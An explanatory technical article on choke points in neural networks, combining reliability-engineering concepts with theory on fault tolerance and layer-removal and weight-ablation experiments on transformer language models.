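# Choke points in neural networks: which parts are single points of failure and how they affect reliability

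## What a choke point in a neural network is

A choke point in a neural network is a part on which so much of the computation depends that losing or corrupting it disables the whole network. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The multipliers, called weights, are set during training, and a large language model has billions of them. Most are expendable. Engineers can delete whole layers from some trained models with little effect on performance, and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which 30–50% of a pretrained model's weights could be removed without any retraining. Yet some language models stop producing sensible text when one particular weight is set to zero. Anyone who wants to shrink a network, or to run it on hardware that occasionally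 makes mistakes, needs to know where its choke points are.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, lay out the design of Meta's Llama models, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table, the embedding, gives each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. From there on the model carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block, and every block adds its result to the vector it started from:

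new vector = old vector + block(normalized old vector)

This running sum is the residual stream. Llama's version of normalization divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of entries, so every block receives an input of the same overall size, however large the stream has grown.

The attention block is the only place where information moves from one token to another. It has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and the ones before it. The weights sum to one, and the head uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens. A matrix then combines the heads' outputs into one vector for the residual stream.

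The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Two matrices, the up-projection and the gate-projection, each expand the token's vector to three or four times its width. The block applies a smooth function that suppresses negative values to the gate-projection's output, then multiplies the result element by element with the up-projection's output. A third matrix, the down-projection, reduces the product to the width of the residual stream. The super weights, single weights whose removal ruins a model's predictions, are in down-projections.

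Many recent models replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with a mixture of experts, which is a set of feed-forward blocks in parallel. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In some models, a handful of experts, called super experts, matter far more than the rest. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more, and the output layer, a matrix, turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities for the next token.

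Because each block adds its output to the vector it receives, the old vector still passes through if that output becomes zero, and later blocks get an incomplete input. The embedding, the final normalization and the output layer have no such bypass, and every prediction goes through them. Super weights are choke points inside ordinary blocks, although the wiring diagram alone would suggest that choke points occur only at the two ends. The addition also preserves bad values. As Sun and colleagues point out, an extreme value that one block adds stays in the stream through all later blocks unless one of them cancels it.

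A graph neural network works on graph data, such as people linked by friendships or atoms linked by bonds. Each layer updates every node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, a step called message passing, so the links in the data help determine which parts of the neural network depend on which others.

### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

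A flipped bit in a stored weight is a fault. It can be caused by a soft error, a brief hardware disturbance that does no lasting damage. The fault stays dormant until a computation uses the weight, which may take a long time in a mixture of experts if the router sends no tokens to the expert containing it. When a computation uses the weight, a wrong number enters the residual stream, and that is an error. If the model then gives a wrong answer, that is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because a slightly wrong vector often still gives the highest score to the same token.

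Failure is harder to define for a language model than for most machines. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) advises engineers to analyse failure rather than success, partly because people agree more easily on what counts as failure, such as an aircraft crash. A model that produces somewhat worse text is more like a valve that opens partway, which the handbook lists among the events that are hard to model. Whether a weight is a single point of failure therefore depends on how much damage one counts as failure.

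### Cut sets, redundancy and shared causes

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the system fail. A minimal cut set extends this idea to a set of parts: the system fails if all of them fail, but not if only some of them do. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* treats a minimal cut set of size one as a single point of failure.

*Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, gives the example of a computer with one bus (the channel that connects its parts), one power supply, two processors and three memory units. It needs only one of the processors and two of the memory units. While the computer is in use, the bus is a minimal cut set by itself, and so is the power supply. The two processors together form another, as does any pair of memory units. Losing all three memory units also brings the computer down, but that set is not minimal, because losing any two is enough. The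 extra processor and the extra memory unit provide redundancy, which means having more parts than the function strictly needs.

Suppose a part works with probability 99%. Three such parts in series, where the system needs all of them, work with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.0%. Three in parallel, where the system needs only one, all fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the system is 99.9999% reliable. But this holds only if the failures are independent. If all three parallel parts draw power from one supply that is itself 99% reliable, the system's reliability falls to 99.0%, about the same as that of a single part without redundancy.

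A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several parts fail at about the same time. NASA uses the term only for causes that the analyst has not already included in the model as separate parts, such as a manufacturing flaw that the parts share. Even a rare shared cause can matter. In the handbook's example, three redundant parts each fail once in a thousand times, so all three fail together once in a billion times if they are independent. If just 1% of failures come from a cause that hits all three, they fail together once in 100,000 times, which is ten thousand times as often. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, similarly found from the operating experience of power plants that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems.

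The parts of a neural network can share many causes of failure. All the heads in a layer read the same normalized vector, and every layer may run on the same faulty chip. Counting parallel parts is therefore of little use in judging reliability unless we also know what those parts have in common.

In a transformer, a further failure might repair some of the damage from an earlier one. Standard fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to find cut sets, assume this never happens. Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks add extremely large values to the residual stream at a few tokens, and that late blocks cancel them by adding the same values with the opposite sign. Losing only a late block would leave the large values in place, but if the early block were lost too, there would be nothing to cancel, so losing both could in principle do less harm.

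### Perplexity and benchmark scores

The usual measure of damage to a language model is perplexity, which expresses how badly the model predicts a text; lower is better. To compute it, one runs the model over a text of T tokens, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms and exponentiates the result:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t) )

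A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing evenly among ten tokens. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) uses perplexity as the main metric because the exponential in its formula makes it very sensitive to local disruptions. The paper also checks the findings on other tasks.

Those other tasks are usually benchmarks, sets of questions scored by the share of right answers. Many are multiple-choice, and the test program takes the offered answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Such scores can hide severe damage. When Subramanian and colleagues set two weights of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to zero, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. They explain that the model only has to rank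 the right answer above three fixed alternatives, which it can still do after largely losing its ability to generate text. In the smaller OLMo-1B, however, the same operation cut ARC-Easy accuracy from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the guessing rate.

Damage can also ruin one skill while barely changing perplexity, because perplexity is an average over all tokens and most tokens in ordinary text have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose some damage leaves 999 tokens in every 1,000 untouched and divides the probability of the remaining one by 1,000. The average negative logarithm rises by about 0.007, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.07, which few people would notice. If the damaged tokens are the results of calculations, scores on a mathematics benchmark could collapse. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, make the related point that a disturbance that is catastrophic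 for one task may be harmless in another. Anyone who says a part is or isn't a choke point should therefore specify the measure.

### Loss, corruption and likelihood

Three questions about a part are easy to confuse: how much damage its loss does, how much damage its corruption does, and how likely either is. NASA's handbook illustrates the difference between loss and corruption with two amplifiers wired in parallel. If one amplifier fails open, it drops out of the circuit and the other carries on, so redundancy protects the system. If one fails short, the whole system fails even though the other amplifier still works.

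Each of the two amplifiers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Of those failures, 90% are open, 5% are short and 5% are of other kinds, which the handbook cautiously counts as fatal. The chance that a single amplifier failure brings the system down is therefore 2 in 10,000. If every amplifier failure were fatal, it would be 2 in 1,000.

In a neural network, loss usually means that a weight or a block's output is replaced with zero, while corruption means that it is replaced with a wrong value, which can be very large. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that multiplying one weight of LLaMA-2-13B by ten raised the model's perplexity to about 4,363, while altering weights at other positions had no noticeable effect.

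Normalization helps explain why a number can do harm when it is wrong, even if removing it would have little effect. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, each equal to 1. Its length is 64, and normalization leaves every entry at 1. Changing one entry to zero makes almost no difference. Changing it to 10,000 raises the length to roughly 10,000, so normalization shrinks each of the other 4,095 entries in the block's input to 0.0064.

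How likely a part is to fail is separate from how much damage its failure does. OLMo-7B has two critical weights among its seven billion, so a random error in one stored weight has about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of hitting either of them. They are among the most fragile points in the model because of the damage their loss does, but the risk of losing them by random accident is negligible. An attacker who knows where they are can target them directly.

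These questions require different kinds of evidence. Theoretical work calculates how many lost or faulty parts a network of a given design can tolerate. Ablation measures the damage from losing part of a trained network, either by removing the part or by replacing its output with a fixed value or one taken from another run. Training experiments investigate why the network came to depend so heavily on that part. Fault injection deliberately corrupts stored weights or computed values. Choosing targets at random estimates the effect of an average hardware error, while searching for the worst targets shows how little corruption is enough to cause serious damage. Hardware tests and records from deployed systems show how often hardware errors actually occur. Tests of protection measure how much of the damage a defence prevents and how much overhead it adds. Most of this work uses open-weight models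 because ablation and fault injection into weights require access to the weights.

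## Theory: how many failed parts a network can tolerate

Engineers traditionally expected neural networks to degrade gracefully, with the output getting only slightly worse if a few neurons failed, much as a brain survives the loss of a few cells. The evidence for this was never consistent. Some of the work reviewed in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) concludes that non-critical parts of a network need not be very reliable, while other work found networks that could not function properly without the parts they lost. An early conference paper, *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, warned that fault tolerance is not automatic and requires a suitable learning scheme. According to *The Faulty Behavior of Feedforward Neural Networks with Hard-Limiting Activation Fuction*, larger networks cope worse than smaller ones when the same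 percentage of connections is faulty.

Theorists therefore ask something narrower: how many parts can fail, and in what way, before the output leaves a stated tolerance?

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, printed in 1956, gave one of the first answers to how many failed parts a network can tolerate. His networks consist of simple switches, which he also called neurons. Each switch is either on or off and errs with a fixed probability ε at each operation, independently of the others. If one final switch delivers the answer, it is a single point of failure, because the network cannot be more reliable than that switch, however reliable the others are.

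One way to control errors is to run three copies of a network on the same input and let a majority switch pass on whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority switch can also err, so the new error probability is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When the failure probability ε is small and the voting is repeated, the error settles near ε + 3ε² instead of growing. With ε at 8%, it settles a little above 10%. Once ε reaches one sixth, voting no longer helps and the error approaches 50%. A construction that works for any network needs ε below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of switches for every step in the longest chain of computation. A chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 switches, which von Neumann said was more than the number of electrons in the universe.

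His second scheme, multiplexing, removes the last-switch limit by replacing every wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle counts as yes if at least 93% of its wires are on, no if at most 7% are on, and a malfunction otherwise. Errors build up as bundles pass through computing steps, so the scheme needs restoring stages to reduce them. One kind of restoring stage shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and takes majorities. If 20% of the wires in a bundle are wrong, one pass reduces that to about 10%, and a second reduces it to 3%. The scheme works only if ε is below 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors.

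The shuffling matters because wires that branch from one source carry the same error, and the voting calculation holds only if errors are independent. Von Neumann conceded that it was also unrealistic to give every switch the same, unchanging error probability. Warren McCulloch, whose work with Walter Pitts had helped prompt the lectures, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

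Later results are more encouraging. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) recounts how Hajek and Weller, and then Evans and Schulman, developed the voting scheme further. *A Note on the Complexity of Reliability in Neural Networks* (Berman, Parberry and Schnitger, 1992) proves that a network of n on/off neurons can withstand random malicious faults if it grows to roughly n log n neurons and each neuron can take as many inputs as it needs. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, 2022) uses error-correcting codes observed in biology to show that neural computation can be made arbitrarily reliable if each neuron's faultiness is below a sharp threshold. It estimates that biological neurons fall below that threshold.

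In all of these networks, somebody puts the redundancy in on purpose. A trained network has whatever redundancy its training happened to leave.

### How many neurons a network can lose

While modelling how the auditory system locates sounds, Neti, Schneider and Young (*Maximally fault tolerant neural networks*, 1992) made fault tolerance part of an optimization problem, but only for the loss of a single neuron. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) extended the theory to many failures. It treats a network as a distributed system in which every neuron is a separate machine that sends messages to the next layer and can fail independently. A lost neuron is said to have crashed. It stops sending, and the others read its value as zero. A corrupted neuron is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, and sends arbitrary values.

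If a network's output is the average of 100 neurons with values between 0 and 1, each neuron has a weight of 1/100, and one crash changes the output by at most 0.01. If the output may be off by at most 0.05, the network tolerates any five crashes. Six crashes can exceed the limit if all six neurons had values near 1.

If one neuron instead has a weight of 0.5 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.5 equally, losing the heavy neuron shifts the output by up to 0.5. That is ten times the limit, so the heavy neuron is a single point of failure. Concentrating the weight also makes the other neurons more expendable. Each now has a weight of about 0.005, so the network can lose any nine of them. Someone who tested both networks by removing neurons at random would probably judge this one more robust.

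El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's theorem for a single layer covers both cases. Suppose a network approximates its target to within ε′ on every input, and its users can accept an error of ε (here a tolerance, where von Neumann's ε was a probability). Let w_m be the largest weight, ignoring sign, from any neuron to the output. The network then stays within ε after any N_fail crashes, provided that

N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m

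If the even network was initially exact, this gives 0.05/0.01 = 5. For the uneven network, it gives 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network can lose even one light neuron. The numerator is how much more error the network can have before it exceeds ε. A network with only the minimum number of neurons needed to reach ε cannot, by definition, lose any.

In a deeper network an error spreads as it travels. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound its effect on the output by a quantity they call forward error propagation:

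Fep = C × Σ(l = 1 to L) [ f_l × K^(L−l) × w_m^(L+1) × Π(l′ = l+1 to L) (N_l′ − f_l′) × w_m^(l′) ]

Here L is the number of layers, N_l the number of neurons in layer l, and f_l the number that fail. The largest weight on connections into layer l is w_m^(l), where layer L+1 is the output. K is the steepest slope of the activation function, the curve that turns a neuron's summed input into its value. C is the largest value a faulty neuron can send, though strictly it should be the largest error, since a neuron that should send 1 but sends −C is off by C + 1. For crashes, C is 1. The network tolerates any set of failures for which Fep is less than ε − ε′.

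A faulty neuron sends an error of at most C to every neuron in the next layer. Each of those neurons multiplies the error by a weight, and its activation function scales the result by at most K. The errors from all the working neurons in that layer can then add up in the layer after it. For the standard sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is 1/4, K is 1/4. If every layer has 100 neurons and the largest weight is 0.1, each further layer can multiply the error by 100 × 0.1 × 1/4 = 2.5, and ten layers can multiply it by about 9,500. If the largest weight is 0.01, the factor is 0.25, and the error shrinks with each layer.

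Small weights and gently sloped activation functions therefore make a network more tolerant of failures, but with smaller weights the network needs more neurons to produce the same output. A gentler activation function also distinguishes less sharply between inputs, so the network may need more neurons and longer training. Extra width helps only if the weights shrink along with it, because otherwise more neurons pass the error on.

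These guarantees cover the worst possible choice of failed neurons, but hardware usually fails at random. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) analyses random failures. It compares a network that averages n inputs, all equal to 1, with one that copies a single input. If each input fails with probability p, the average damage is the same in both networks, but its variance is p/n for the average and about p for the copy. In the 100-neuron example, with p at one in a thousand, the uneven network exceeds its limit about once in a thousand trials, and the even network about once in a billion, because six neurons have to fail together.

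The same reasoning applies to whole layers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues find that, for a fixed total number of neurons, a network tolerates the most failures when its neurons are balanced across layers, and that a layer with too few neurons becomes a single point of failure.

### Counting paths through a residual network

The bounds above are for networks in which every signal passes through every layer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image-recognition networks in which each block adds its output to its input, as in a transformer. With three blocks f1, f2 and f3 and input y0, the output is

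y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)) + f3(y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)))

In a residual network, a signal can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes the half of the paths that go through it, leaving 2^(n−1). A plain chain of layers has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it. Veit and colleagues offer this as the reason their residual networks usually survived the deletion of one block while a plain network did not.

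The main network that Veit and colleagues tested had 54 blocks. Deleting ten of them leaves 2^44 of 2^54 paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is an error). The network still works with so few paths, which suggests that most of them matter little. Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient, the training signal, reached the input along paths of different lengths. Most paths go through about half the blocks, and more than 95% go through 19 to 35 of them. Yet almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Short paths are also more likely to survive a deletion. Removing one block destroys half of all paths, but only about 9% of those that go through five blocks.

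Counting paths cannot identify a choke point, because every block lies on exactly half of them and so appears equally important. Veit and colleagues found that blocks which reduce the image's resolution mattered more than the rest. Deleting a block also affects the paths that remain. Blocks are nonlinear, so f3 applied to a sum is not the sum of f3 applied to each term, and deleting f1 changes what f2 and f3 compute. If a late block works properly only when f1 has added a particular large value to the stream, deleting f1 also spoils the paths through that late block that we counted as intact.

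### Removing several parts at once

A theory of what happens when several parts are removed at once has to describe what each part contributes. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a network that chooses between two answers, A and B. Several components, called carriers, each add a vector to the residual stream, and a linear readout converts the sum into a score that is positive for A and negative for B.

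Suppose a network outputs A when its score is positive and B when it is negative. Two carriers each contribute +1 on inputs whose correct answer is A and −1 on inputs whose correct answer is B, and the rest of the network contributes a total of +0.5 on every input. The scores are then 2.5 for A and −1.5 for B. Removing one carrier changes them to 1.5 and −0.5, which still give the correct answers. The two carriers form a minimal cut set of size two, because removing both leaves a score of 0.5 on every input and the network always outputs A.

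Khemais calls this conditional collapse and proves exactly when it happens. Both scores become the average of the two original scores if and only if the removed contributions on the two inputs add up to zero and nothing that remains distinguishes the inputs. The network then always gets one of the two inputs wrong, and the sign of the average determines which.

The example also shows how two common experiments, patching and deletion, can give different results for the same part. Patching replaces a component's output with its output from a run on another input. Patching one carrier from the A input into the B run changes its contribution from −1 to +1 and the score from −1.5 to 0.5, which flips the answer, but deleting the same carrier leaves the answer unchanged. Patching measures the difference between a carrier's contributions on the two inputs, while deletion measures its contribution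 on one. A part may therefore be important even if deleting it doesn't change the answer, because a backup can hide its role.

In a real transformer the contributions are not independent. An attention head writes to the stream before the feed-forward block in the same layer reads it, so deleting the head changes that block's output too. If r is the stream before the feed-forward block, η is what the deleted head had added, and g is normalization followed by the feed-forward block, the simple theory misses a term

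g(r − η) − g(r)

It is exactly zero when only the feed-forward block is deleted. For small η, it is roughly proportional to η, and Khemais bounds the remainder by a constant times the square of η's length.

Khemais tested the theory on five four-layer transformers trained on a lookup task. Each network saw three key–value pairs, a marker and one more symbol. The marker determined whether that symbol was the key to look up or a substitute that the network first had to translate back into the key. Across 39 combinations of deleted carriers, the simple theory predicted the damaged network's answers less often when the measured interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). A cut-off seemed to separate good predictions from bad in the first 14 combinations, but nine of the full 39 violated it. The exact conditions for collapse never hold in practice,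 so Khemais also derived an approximate version that guarantees collapse when the deviations are small enough. The predicted collapse occurred in 44.5% of the tested cases, but the guarantee applied to only 10%.

An ordinary fault tree cannot represent one of the five networks, because a second deletion restored an ability that the first had damaged. Deleting a single attention head made the network translate symbols that it should have taken literally, so it got 93% of those cases wrong. Also deleting the feed-forward block in the same layer brought accuracy on those cases back to 99.7%, but the network then failed on 97.7% of the cases that did need translation.

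Evidence from a model trained on ordinary text is more limited. In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais extended the mathematics to parts in different layers and examined how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Collapse appeared in most of the five test cases, and a measurable interaction appeared in three.

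### Where the theory stops

The bounds require a limit on how large a value a faulty part can send. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that without one, no network can tolerate even a single Byzantine neuron, because a large enough wrong value overwhelms all the others. In the evenly weighted 100-neuron network, one faulty neuron stays within tolerance only if its error is at most 5. Von Neumann's switches and the neurons of Berman and colleagues have a built-in limit, since at worst they output on instead of off. Floating-point numbers also have a limit, but it is far too high to help. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10^36.

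Transformers also lack the fixed slope K because, as Khemais notes, no single constant limits how strongly attention can amplify a change across all possible inputs. One can calculate a limit for the values a particular run produces, and Khemais's limit held at all 12 places checked in Qwen. But nobody has yet combined such limits across all the layers of a model into a useful guarantee.

Even where worst-case bounds apply, they are usually loose. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bound tight because some combination of weights, inputs and failures reaches it, but this happens only when every failing neuron has the largest weight and all the errors shift the output in the same direction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a standard bound, which multiplies one factor per layer, grows exponentially with depth because the factors are rarely below one. An exact answer would require testing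 every subset of neurons, or 2^n runs for n neurons. They prove that even approximating the average damage is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Their own faster estimate assumes that neighbouring neurons compute similar things and that no neuron's incoming weights are much larger than the others'. A network that depends on one weight violates those assumptions, so the estimate is least reliable for networks with the worst choke points.

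Training provides some protection against small random failures. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that these failures leave the average loss (the error that training minimizes) almost unchanged at the end of successful training, when small changes to the weights no longer reduce it. Deleting a weight on which everything depends is a large change, so this result does not cover it. Ordinary training also measures the loss only with every part working. If all 100 neurons in the earlier example have the same value on every input, the even and uneven networks give identical outputs and have identical losses, so minimizing the loss does not favour the even one. To favour it, El-Mhamdi and colleagues had to add penalties to the loss, including one that grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest total incoming weights in a layer.

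## Layer-removal experiments: which depths a network cannot lose

Ordinary training does not favour an even spread of work across layers, so the direct way to learn how much a trained network depends on a layer is to disable that layer and measure the damage. The experimenter runs the intact network on a test set, then reruns it with a different single layer disabled each time. A model with 32 layers needs 32 reruns. Testing every combination of layers is impractical, because there are 496 ways to remove two of 32 layers and about 28 million ways to remove nine. Researchers therefore use a rule to choose which layers to remove together, and the results depend heavily on the rule.

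Researchers disable a layer in several ways. They can delete or skip it, which in a residual network passes the vectors unchanged to the next layer. They can also reset it to the random weights it had before training. Some overwrite it with weights from neighbouring layers, which replaces it with a wrong layer instead of removing it.

### From image recognition to language models

In an early experiment of this kind, Veit and colleagues (2016) compared residual and plain image-recognition networks. Deleting any single layer reduced the plain network's accuracy to chance. In 2019, *Are All Layers Created Equal?* by Zhang, Bengio and Singer tested resetting layers instead of deleting them. Resetting some layers to their initial weights barely reduced accuracy, while resetting others reduced it to chance.

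Early results suggested that large language models have many redundant layers. *ShortGPT* (Men et al., 2024) scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of the vectors passing through it, then removed the lowest-scoring layers. Removing ten of LLaMA-2-13B's 40 layers this way lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, only from 55.0% to 52.2%. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues could remove up to half the layers of some models before question-answering scores collapsed, although they briefly retrained the shortened models. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) reports that removing the last quarter of a model's layers matches or beats using more elaborate rules to choose which quarter to remove.

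Other results pointed to layers that a model can't lose. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, found a few early "cornerstone" layers, and removing any one of them could reduce a model to guessing. Men and colleagues found that removing the feed-forward block of the last layer could also be catastrophic. A common summary of these findings is that the early and late layers are essential and the middle ones are spare.

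### The 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, profiled SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million weights and 30 layers, numbered from 0. The experiment replaced each layer's weights with the average of the neighboring layers' weights and measured perplexity on ten English sentences. The intact model had a perplexity of 22.60.

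| Layer | Change in perplexity | Layer | Change in perplexity | Layer | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 10 | +9,870.7% | 20 | +25.9% |
| 1 | +2,737.1% | 11 | +63,419.2% | 21 | +23.5% |
| 2 | +186.0% | 12 | +6.3% | 22 | +27.8% |
| 3 | +13.4% | 13 | +24.4% | 23 | +66.6% |
| 4 | +22.7% | 14 | +5.0% | 24 | +115.2% |
| 5 | +8.3% | 15 | +11.1% | 25 | +23.2% |
| 6 | +9.4% | 16 | +20.3% | 26 | +19.4% |
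| 7 | +20.3% | 17 | −0.6% | 27 | +134.8% |
| 8 | +2,395.6% | 18 | +16.9% | 28 | +211.5% |
| 9 | +378.1% | 19 | +2.6% | 29 | 0.0% |

Removing layer 11 raised the model's perplexity to about 14,400, while removing layer 17 lowered it by 0.14 points. A drop that small on ten sentences is weak evidence for Wietrzykowski's claim that layer 17 is an "anti-layer" that harms the model. Removing any one of nine layers at least doubled perplexity, and four of those, layers 8 to 11, form a block in the middle of the network's first two thirds.

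Six of the 28 layers with two neighbours meet the paper's definition of redundant, a change of less than 10%. The paper's count of ten, a third of the model, is too high. Its table labels only nine layers redundant, including layer 3, at 13.4%. Layers 0 and 29 are also among the nine, but each has only one neighbour, so their zeros are probably placeholders rather than measurements. When Wietrzykowski added random noise to layer 29 in another test, perplexity rose to 1,289, which is hard to reconcile with redundancy.

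The experiment also replaced a layer with the average of its two neighbours rather than removing it. Wietrzykowski found a correlation of −0.50 between successive layer-to-layer changes in weights, and interprets this as an oscillation. But layers with unrelated weights would also give −0.50, because both changes include the layer between them, with opposite signs. If the weights are unrelated, the average of two neighbours is roughly an arbitrary layer, and the figure for layer 11 measures the harm of putting a wrong layer there. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, likewise found that averaging two layers' weights can distort a model's output enormously even if the layers can replace each other with little effect.

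### Profiles of larger models

Wietrzykowski warns that ten sentences cannot cover everything a model does, and that the profile may not hold for models with billions of weights. Larger models do have different profiles.

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, deleted single layers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each, and measured perplexity on web text. Deleting one of the earliest layers raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, the damage grew with depth. Neither model had a critical block like the one a third of the way into SmolLM2.

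Garcia deleted individual layers from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Perplexity rose by 2.5% without layer 17, 6.6% without layer 10, 11.2% without layer 32 and 23.0% without layer 1. Deleting layer 6 raised it by 73.9%, while deleting layer 7 raised it by only 9.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting layer 11 or layer 25 raised perplexity by 9.2%, and deleting layer 2 raised it by 24.1%.

A middle layer can be a choke point. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy OLMo lost when each layer was removed, on a scale where a 100% loss means falling to chance. Removing layer 16 of 32 caused an average loss of 66% across ten datasets and left the model no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Removing layer 8 also caused an unusually large loss.

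### Damage from several layers does not add up

If layers were independent, the damage from removing several would equal the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. That sum is a fairly close estimate for GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 24 layers. Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, a total of 17.0%. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%. Garcia attributes the excess to the altered vectors that later layers receive.

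Early layers can interact much more strongly than deeper ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting either layer 2 or layer 3 alone degraded the model by less than 25%, but deleting layers 2, 3 and 5 together degraded it by 490%. Deleting three adjacent deeper layers, 9 to 11, degraded it by 39%.

In Qwen3-8B, deleting a third layer partly reversed the damage from deleting two. Perplexity was 12.09 with the model intact, 14.88 without layer 1, and 63.20 without layers 1 and 2, but it fell to 25.60 when Garcia also deleted layer 3. If a perplexity above 50 counts as failure, layers 1 and 2 are a cut set, yet the model no longer fails when layer 3 is removed as well. An ordinary fault tree therefore cannot represent this model either.

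Because of these interactions, removing the layers that matter least individually may not be the best choice. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two least important layers were 27 and 10. Removing both gave a perplexity of 15.45, while removing 10 and 11 gave 15.43. That difference is trivial, but the differences between selection rules grow as more layers are removed. Ding and colleagues measured perplexity with many random sets of layers missing, trained a small network to predict it for untested sets, and estimated each layer's average contribution across them. They compared this method with ShortGPT's rule and with SLEB, which removes layers one by one and reassesses the rest after each removal. Both models in the table have 32 layers, and the perplexities are for Wikipedia text.

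| Model and rule | 3 removed | 6 removed | 9 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, ShortGPT | 16.7 | 36.4 | 82.0 | 158.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, SLEB | 14.2 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 58.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Ding and colleagues | 14.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ShortGPT | 23.9 | 84.6 | 2,549.7 | 15,138.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SLEB | 20.4 | 33.6 | 63.8 | 126.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Ding and colleagues | 18.6 | 25.4 | 45.3 | 304.5 |

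Llama-3-8B collapses when it loses the nine layers selected by ShortGPT's rule. Removing a different nine still damages it badly, leaving it with a perplexity of 45, but does not make it collapse. A failed removal is evidently evidence only about the particular set of layers removed, and removing another set of the same size may do far less harm.

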